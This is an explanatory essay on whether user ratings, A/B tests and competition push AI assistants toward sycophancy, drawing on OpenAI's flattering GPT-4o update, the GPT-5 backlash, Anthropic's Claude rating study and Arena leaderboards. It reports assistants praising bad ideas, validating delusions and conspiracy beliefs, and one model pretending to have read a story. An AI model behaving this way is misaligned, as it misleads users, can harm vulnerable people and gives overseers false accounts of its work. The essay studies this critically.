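# Does User Choice Among Competing AI Assistants Select for Flattery?

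## How user choice could make an assistant more flattering

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and give advice in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a passage, and that its developer then trains further to give useful answers. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the evidence or an impartial judgment supports. Users may be one of several causes. They can choose among competing assistants, and developers track which answers users like and which versions bring them back. If agreeable assistants get more approval, developers may make their assistants more agreeable without anyone intending it. Selection for flattery is a process like this, in which versions or products gain users or survive testing because they flatter more.

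*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) begins with two conversations about intermittent fasting. In one, the user asks about the evidence and adds that there is surely a lot of science behind the practice. The assistant agrees and calls the results promising. In the other, the user asks the same question but mentions having read that fasting is mostly a fad, no better than ordinary dieting. The assistant replies that the user is right to be skeptical and that the case looks weak. Both answers mention that researchers are still studying the long-term effects, and either would seem balanced on its own. The evidence on fasting is the same for both users, so the difference between the answers can only come from the users' hints. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its assistants should behave, the facts in an answer to an objective question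 should not depend on how the user phrases it.

An assistant can agree with a user without praising them, and the reverse. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses an arithmetic example in which a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5. Accepting that answer is sycophantic agreement, while telling the user "You are fantastic" is sycophantic praise, whether or not the assistant also accepts the answer. Here, "flattery" means only the praise, but a "flattering" version or product is one that does more of either.

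*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts politeness, empathy and genuine agreement as sycophantic only when they displace the assistant's independent judgment. An answer can meet this definition without containing a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use a broader definition that includes affirming the user as a person. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the user but still validated them. In a survey cited by Cheng and Reshidi, experts agreed that sycophancy is a serious problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviors qualify. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about sycophancy partly because they measured different things.

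### How a company trains, tests and releases an assistant

OpenAI describes its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company starts with a base model already trained on text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

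A score of this sort is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and to users' liking. The weights matter as much as the list, since training will lower a model's score on one signal slightly if that raises the weighted total. Human preferences usually enter through comparisons. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict these picks and use it to score answers. A company can also use the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives a single answer.

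A candidate version then goes through tests, which at OpenAI include standard question sets, safety evaluations, and long sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model to see whether anything feels wrong. If the candidate looks good, the company runs an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing ratings and usage. Staff weigh all these results and decide whether to launch. This cycle repeats often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each combined many smaller adjustments that it had tested separately.

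The end result is the default assistant, a commercial model as it normally answers, with no added instruction to agree or disagree. Experimenters also call it the baseline. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, compares a baseline with three versions made by changing the model's written instructions, one "objective", one softly sycophantic and one hard sycophantic.

### Where users' choices enter

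Users can first push an assistant toward agreement through the ratings used in training, where people choose between answers. Their choices count even if they never leave an assistant, pay for one or become customers, and they affect everyone who later uses the model. Cheng and Reshidi list this among the leading explanations of sycophancy, because raters who compare answers side by side often prefer the one that agrees with the user.

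In an A/B test, the company chooses between whole versions of an assistant. Users influence that choice, often without knowing it, through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their picks in side-by-side comparisons, and their retention, which is the share of them who come back after a day, week or month. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that had done well in such a test, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

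By competition, most people mean choice between rival products. Users exercise that choice by switching, or moving some or all of their use from one provider to another. This is easy for some users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 388 active, technology-minded users of seven assistants and found that 82.4% used two or more. Such people can shift a few questions a week from one assistant to another without canceling anything. They are not typical of the public, though, and even among them 71.9% had started with ChatGPT, which suggests that being first matters a lot.

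Only the last of these depends on having rivals. A monopolist's assistant could still become more flattering if the company trained it on thumbs ratings and launched whichever version won its A/B tests. Competition might weaken or strengthen that tendency, depending on what makes users switch.

### A small majority and a single default

An invented example shows how differently a market and a company can treat the same preference. Suppose two assistants start with half the users each, and one is more flattering. Every month 10% of all users reconsider, and 55% of those who do so pick the flattering one. The other 90% stay put. If the flattering assistant's share this month is *s*, its share next month is

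0.9*s* + 0.1 × 0.55.

The more flattering assistant's share rises from 50% to 50.5% after one month. The gap between its share and 55% shrinks by a tenth each month, so the share is about 53.6% after a year and 54.6% after two, and it never passes 55%. The less flattering assistant loses a few customers but keeps a large business serving the people who prefer it.

If a single company instead tests the two versions on its own users and gives everyone the winner, a 55 to 45 win for the flattering version means that all users get it, including the 45% who preferred the other. A 51 to 49 win would have the same effect, whereas in the market the size of the majority determines how far the market shifts. With 10,000 independent votes, the typical chance error in a percentage is about half a point, so a large company could clearly distinguish 55% from an even split.

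*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026, and 45% of that is 450 million people. The example is deliberately simplified. Real users care about much besides agreement, companies look at more than one number, and a company could let users pick a style, which would bring back something like the 55–45 split. The example also doesn't show whether the next test, between the new default and a still more flattering candidate, would go the same way.

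### What would have to be true

The existence of sycophantic assistants does not settle the matter. A model might flatter because of its training examples, or because, as some research suggests, larger models that developers have trained to follow instructions also become more sycophantic. Nor is it enough that a flattering version won, since it may have won by being faster or better at code. The claim that user choice selects for flattery needs four things:

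1. Users prefer more agreement than they now get.
2. They do not notice its cost in time to choose differently.
3. Their liking changes whether they return, switch or pay.
4. Providers measure this and act on it.

The opening condition requires that users prefer more flattery than they now get. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again, and they warn that developers may therefore have little incentive to fix the problem. But their live-chat experiment compared a less agreeable assistant with one that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do. This is good evidence that people prefer the present level to less, but it does not show that they want more. Conlon and Schwardmann did test more, and their participants liked it less. They suggest that existing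 models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation people like best. The two findings are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to about the current level and then falls. In that case user choice would maintain sycophancy without increasing it.

Whether an assistant loses customers by flattering them depends on how soon they connect the flattery with the harm it caused. Someone whose assistant praised a weak business plan may work out a year later what went wrong, and even then may not connect it with the praise. There is some reason to expect that users won't make the connection soon enough. People may accept an answer that matches their expectations and look harder at one that surprises them, a habit on which Cheng and Reshidi base their theory. Users would then scrutinize an assistant that errs in their favor less than one that errs against them.

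Liking an assistant's answers may also not be enough to make a user change subscriptions. Respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks* complained mostly about made-up facts and about content moderation, meaning the limits on what an assistant will discuss. They were about equally satisfied with all the leading products, which stood out for different reasons, such as ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for its technical strength and DeepSeek for being free. These differences could easily affect users' choices more than differences in agreeableness do. Selection through training ratings does not require users to switch, however, because a thumbs-up can influence the next version whether or not the user ever comes back.

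Providers almost certainly measure how users respond. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to subscribe for the long term. Providers also act under pressure. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". But a company can use such signals and still correct for flattery if it knows its users reward it, and OpenAI says it now tries to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. It remains to be shown that providers follow user signals when those signals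 favor flattery.

The cases that follow, from chatbots and from older professions, test these conditions.

### Services whose quality the client cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after receiving it, so its drawbacks can stay hidden. The term goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), which added it to an existing list of types of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, illustrates the earlier types with everyday purchases. Buyers already know what petrol is, they need to inspect clothes before buying them, and they find out what a wine is like by drinking it.

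Customers may never find out whether they needed the service they bought. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell that the cheaper repair would have been enough. Similarly, a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city cannot tell whether the driver took a direct route. Patients face the same problem with medical treatment, and knowledge seems to make a difference there. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

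Much of the help people ask assistants for is hard to check. A user can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but has no such test for advice about a quarrel with a sister, and can immediately judge only whether the answer was pleasant. Flattery should therefore survive better in personal advice than in programming. Consistent with this, Cheng and Reshidi cite work that finds more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer.

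Professions that depend on their clients' choices or ratings faced this problem long before chatbots. Students rate their teachers, patients rate their doctors and can leave them, and companies hire the auditors who check their books. A satisfaction score is a client's rating of a professional or institution, such as a student evaluation or a patient survey, and is roughly equivalent to the thumbs ratings users give an assistant. The professional's counterpart to sycophancy is leniency, which means giving clients the grade, prescription, certificate or pass they want when a stricter standard would refuse it. These professions have decades of records, often with an outside measure of the right answer, and people have tried remedies and observed their effects. Even the ordinary trade in credence goods has remedies, such as separating doctors from pharmacies so that doctors can't profit from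 the drugs they prescribe.

The comparison between these professionals and AI assistants is closer in some respects than in others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's dishonest mechanic sells people something they would refuse if they understood it, whereas a lenient inspector gives clients what they came for while other people bear the harm. A car owner who wants a pass knows it, but someone asking about fasting may sincerely want to know whether it works, and would be annoyed to learn that the answer depended on the hint. Professionals also become lenient one at a time, so a strict teacher can stay strict when a colleague is generous. When a company changes its assistant's default behavior, the change reaches all its users at once.

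## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its aftermath

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI spent much of the next year adjusting it to users' tastes. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new version that users tended to prefer in experiments. The company said it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but was still researching how to measure this. A developer that chooses versions by user preference can select for a trait without having identified it.

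*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how the tuning worked. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they preferred, then trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their picks. Early versions trained heavily on these picks did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but one person who worked on the model described a "wow" bump in daily users. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

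### The version called HH

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the April update was developed, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI had started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important metric for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. That month, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

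HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. In the release note, OpenAI told users about better memory and problem-solving, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive.

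Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account would mean that OpenAI had a fair idea of what its test users were rewarding, while the company's would mean that it relied on the test results without understanding why users liked the model. In either case, OpenAI concedes that it launched HH because the people who tried it liked it.

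HH also allows a comparison between the usual amount of flattery and more of it, which the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues did not. The comparison is messy because HH also came with changes to memory and fresher data, and some users may have come back for those. OpenAI did not give the size of HH's lead in either of its two public explanations.

### The rollback and OpenAI's explanations

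OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, called HH, from the start. They complained that it praised them lavishly and called them geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

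OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a more technical account on May 2, it explained that the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

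Some made-up numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while thumbs ratings give them 5 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two adjustments that each shifted a fifth of the weight to thumbs ratings would both pass when tested separately, but together they would reverse the ranking. Training would then push the model toward flattery, even though each signal still scored both answers the same as before.

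OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behavior and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

It is harder to explain why people in the A/B test liked a model that the public ridiculed within hours. The critics may have been different people from those who liked it. The people who complained were those who cared enough to post, and the average user may have gone on liking HH all weekend. Users may also tire of repeated praise, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Or they may have enjoyed being told their ideas were brilliant, and recognized this as flattery only when others posted conversations showing that the model said the same to everyone. OpenAI's explanations contain no figures on ratings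 or return visits after the launch, so the episode doesn't show which of these mattered most.

The reversal shows that public complaint can stop a flattering version. It is weaker evidence that users leave because of flattery, since HH lasted only a few days and OpenAI did not mention losing customers. The complaints also had a limited effect. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its behavior as more balanced. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve that version's gains in math, science and coding.

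Milder flattery had thus been public for a month without an outcry, and it continued after the rollback. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. How far the chatbot caused such crises is disputed, and Low reports OpenAI's view that the question remains open. But the emails suggest that the people most affected by flattery are unlikely to complain about it.

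### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on August 7, 2025. OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable" and said it used fewer unnecessary emojis. Users could choose one of four optional personalities, which TechRound lists as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, but GPT-4o was no longer an option. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that OpenAI removed its older models from the consumer apps with no transition period. Anyone who reopened an old conversation got replies from GPT-5.

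Users protested immediately. Complaints quickly filled a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some participants said they had canceled their subscriptions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Altman gave way the next day, promising to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how many people used it. By August 12 it was available to all paying users. He also admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's traits mattered to people.

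OpenAI made its assistant less flattering, customers protested, and the company backed down within a day. This is weaker evidence that user choice selects for flattery than it first appears, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than flattery, and the protesters may not have represented many users.

### What users said they missed

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something close to it, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6.3% did both. Nearly three fifths fell into none of Lai's categories. Users who were attached to GPT-4o did not necessarily want flattery. Someone who called it a friend may have valued its patience or humor as much as its praise. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026)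 mentions users who complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o.

Some users did miss the praise. According to Ticong, subscribers in the Reddit session told Altman that GPT-4o appealed to them partly because its style could feel supportive or even complimentary. Others missed its warmth, which is not sycophantic in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to measure what prompted descriptions of the newer models as "cold" and "soulless". As its title indicates, the paper does not attribute them to a loss of empathy.

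Habit probably mattered as well. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT. People had learned its quirks and built working routines around them. One creative professional quoted by Lai called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. The way OpenAI removed it made things worse. Posts that explicitly described the change as coercive were more likely to demand rights and a say in the matter, though Lai treats this as an association, not as evidence of cause.

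GPT-5 also had faults unrelated to tone. It replaced the menu from which users had chosen a model with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. The router was broken for part of the launch, and Altman conceded that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who resented the loss of control, and quotes an AI executive who thought people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. One Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction and wanted more honest criticism than GPT-5 gave, complaining that it made things up and pretended to have read a story.

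To isolate the effect of flattery, OpenAI would have had to change only that. Its response to the backlash doesn't isolate the effect either, because within days it restored GPT-4o, repaired the router, doubled usage limits for Plus subscribers and promised a warmer GPT-5. At most, the protest supports the conclusion that some users wanted GPT-4o's style back and that flattery was part of that style.

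### "Code Orange"

GPT-5 remained the default, but within weeks Altman told reporters that OpenAI had already made its tone "warmer", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*, which relays a CNBC report. In mid-October he wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and promised a version that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. He said it would act like a friend only if the user wanted that.

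The same month, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to the company's Slack. Low says OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" in the spring, over sycophancy, and put more resources into fixing it.

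The announcement is the clearest sign in this case that competition between companies, and not just a company's tests on its own users, can put a less validating assistant at a disadvantage. Turley linked competitive pressure to the safer model's weaker appeal, and the memo included a numerical target for winning users back. But the reported target was for daily users, which a company can also increase with faster answers or better images. The report does not show that OpenAI ordered staff to make ChatGPT more agreeable.

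Turley's diagnosis may also have been wrong. The app-analytics firm Apptopia estimates that the number of daily ChatGPT users stopped growing in early September, about a month after GPT-5 came out. It also finds that Americans' time in the app fell from a peak of 28 minutes a day to 20.5, but that peak was on July 30, eight days before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Google released its popular image generator, Nano Banana, in August, and it briefly took the Gemini app past ChatGPT to the top of the app store. The decline also disappears over a longer period, since the research group Epoch AI puts time in the ChatGPT app at 17 minutes a day in November, about 6% more than in March, when GPT-4o was the default. Even if people did spend less time with ChatGPT that fall, these figures cannot show whether they missed being flattered.

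Altman was still concerned about competition in December, when he declared the "code red" and called for better use of user signals. According to Low, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the engagement they brought. The company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review and testing. It was trying to keep the benefits of the method that had helped produce HH while limiting the flattery.

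### How many people wanted GPT-4o?

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said the newer models already had the personality improvements and controls for warmth that GPT-4o's admirers had asked for.

That suggests a loud minority, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how many people shared the feeling. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, almost four posts each, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The campaign continued for months, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag up to March 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer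 service as the model's retirement approached.

But the 0.1% figure understates the demand. Only paying users could select GPT-4o after August. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. They also had to pick it from a menu, and from late September ChatGPT could switch them to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation. Some who had protested in August may have been content with a warmer GPT-5.1 or 5.2.

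Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000. OpenAI's own analysis after GPT-5's release found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million of those weekly users. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Altman put the share of users with an "unhealthy" relationship to the chatbot at "way under" 1%.

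The size of the group may matter less than its ability to complain publicly. A day after removing GPT-4o, Altman promised to restore it, long before he could know how many people would use it. In April, too, OpenAI had responded to complaints within days. Vocal users demanded less flattery in the spring and the return of a more flattering model in the summer. Public complaint is therefore an unreliable check on sycophancy, since it depends on who is upset enough to post. Test users may push more consistently in one direction, but HH is the only version whose results with test users have become public in any detail.

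### The tone of later models

OpenAI's descriptions of its later default models suggest moves both toward and away from flattery, whereas steady pressure from users' preferences should have made the models more flattering. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was warmer and more conversational, and came with eight personalities (*OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities*). On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model's tone "more measured and grounded". GPT-5.3 Instant followed in March with fewer caveats, and a further update cut teasers such as "You'll never believe", which are meant to keep people in a conversation.

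In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, which it said was more to the point but kept the warmth that made ChatGPT enjoyable. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) said the changes could increase people's reliance on the assistant. An update later that month also reduced sycophancy, according to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful". GPT-6 replaced GPT‑5.6 Sol in ordinary chats in October.

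These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own products, and "more natural" is vague, but they don't fit easily with a simple drift toward flattery. OpenAI seems to have concluded from the two backlashes that people want warmth and that it can provide it without so much agreement. The personality settings serve the same purpose, but only for people who use them. Willison notes that before GPT-5, many people had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default.

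## Ratings, leaderboards and retention data from chatbots in use

OpenAI never published the data on ratings and return visits that led it to launch HH. The closest public substitute comes from its competitor Anthropic, whose users can also give Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) identified conversations that could undermine users' judgment and checked how users had rated them.

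### Thumbs ratings of Claude conversations

The study covers three kinds of risk. An assistant can distort a user's beliefs, for instance by agreeing that colleagues are spying on them. It can distort their values, such as by judging right and wrong for someone who keeps asking whether they are a good person. It can also distort their actions, such as by writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word.

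Two language models sorted the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant ones, such as those about debugging code, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's, though that is an easy standard to meet with only four levels.

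Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

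Users rated a separate set of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, and gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and for those with potential to distort values or actions.

The pattern reversed for some users who seemed to have been harmed. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user reporting that they had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users' values or actions had been distorted. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

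Both results follow partly from the definitions. A conversation counted as an actual distortion of values or actions only if it contained regret or something like it, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. A distorted belief could count if the user thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and that user is probably pleased. The exception is still important because a user who believes in the conspiracy sees nothing to complain about, and developers can't use ratings to find mistakes that users haven't noticed.

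Timing may also account for some of the high ratings. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% between June and October 2025, and risky conversations also became more common among the rated ones during 2025, especially after May. A group of conversations drawn mostly from those later months would exceed the 79.8% average by up to three points even if users didn't care about the risk. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics, so it doesn't arise simply because people who ask about relationships rate more generously than people who ask about code. But users didn't see a more cautious answer to the same question, so the ratings don't show that they would have preferred the risky one.

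Not all of this is flattery. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs, but someone who asks for a ready-made text message wants to avoid making a decision, and may not want praise or agreement. In one test conversation from the study, a user has second thoughts about confronting a roommate over late bills. The answer that the researchers' grader marked as disempowering pushes back hardest and tells the user to send the message. The growing share of risky conversations is also not good evidence of growing sycophancy, because Anthropic says that sycophantic behavior has declined with each generation of its models, and different people may have started leaving ratings.

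That test conversation comes from an experiment on what Anthropic's training rewards. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each, and checked which ones scored highest on a standard preference model, the kind developers train to predict which answers people will pick. Choosing answers by this score neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much, whereas users who left ratings appeared to prefer such answers.

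The researchers also compared each topic's popularity with its riskiness, month by month. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, the mental health conversations also tended to be riskier, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development the correlation was −0.92. These correlations are weak evidence about what users want, because they would also appear if risk was rising in every topic while mental health's share grew and software development's share shrank.

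### How Arena turns votes into rankings

Thumbs ratings concern a single product, but the website Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, lets people compare products directly. According to LMArena, a user's question goes to two anonymous models, and the user votes for the better response. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Developers closely follow the leaderboard these votes produce, and LMArena told its voters that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released".

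Not every model meets every other equally often, so a simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors. It gives each model a score, and if model A has the score *a* and model B has *b*, the chance that A wins a vote is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by 0.4 has about a 60% chance. The published scores are those that best fit all the votes.

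A high score may reflect better answers or just better-looking ones. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the two in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by adding measures of style to the formula. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length, so 520 words against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 words against 20 gives 0.33. They then used the votes to estimate how much length affects a model's chance of winning. If 0.3 of a model's 0.4 lead came from longer answers, it would win only about 52% of votes against a rival whose answers were as long as its own.

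Length mattered much more than headings, bold type or lists. With style held constant, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Arena later extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, with a language model grading each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

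This is decent evidence that voters like enthusiasm but weak evidence about sycophancy. Arena told the grading model to ignore what users had written, so its scores don't distinguish cheerful answers that agreed with users from those that corrected them. The comparison is also observational, and more capable models may happen to be more cheerful.

### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as a downloadable model and promoted its results on LMArena, where it ranked second. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged using a different version for the leaderboard, an "experimental chat version". Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies, published more than 2,000 of the contests between models, and added the public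 version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to an X post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say that the results did not apply to the model people could download.

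The gap between 2nd and 32nd place suggests that tuning a model to please voters can greatly raise its rank, but it is less clear what pleased them. When The Decoder switched on the adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to fifth, so length and formatting explain at most a small part of the gap. Its enthusiastic tone probably explains some more, since it also lost ground under the adjustment for sentiment. The rest could come from humor, agreement with the user, or better answers. Small differences near the top shouldn't carry much weight. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which model comes first.

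A developer can also adapt to voters without deliberately tuning a model for them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarizes a critique by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many variants on the leaderboard and published only the best performer. Like OpenAI's A/B tests, this could favor agreeable variants, though the voters need not be the company's own customers. Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena showed the big companies' closed models more often, which gave those companies more data to learn from. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them.

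### Do voters reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tested this directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to find claims that users had made, assess whether each claim was sound, and rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On about 400 test examples, the model's labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched people's labels more than 90% of the time.

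In 12,759 examples from Chatbot Arena, the two answers were equally agreeable 51.8% of the time. Voters chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of examples and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time.

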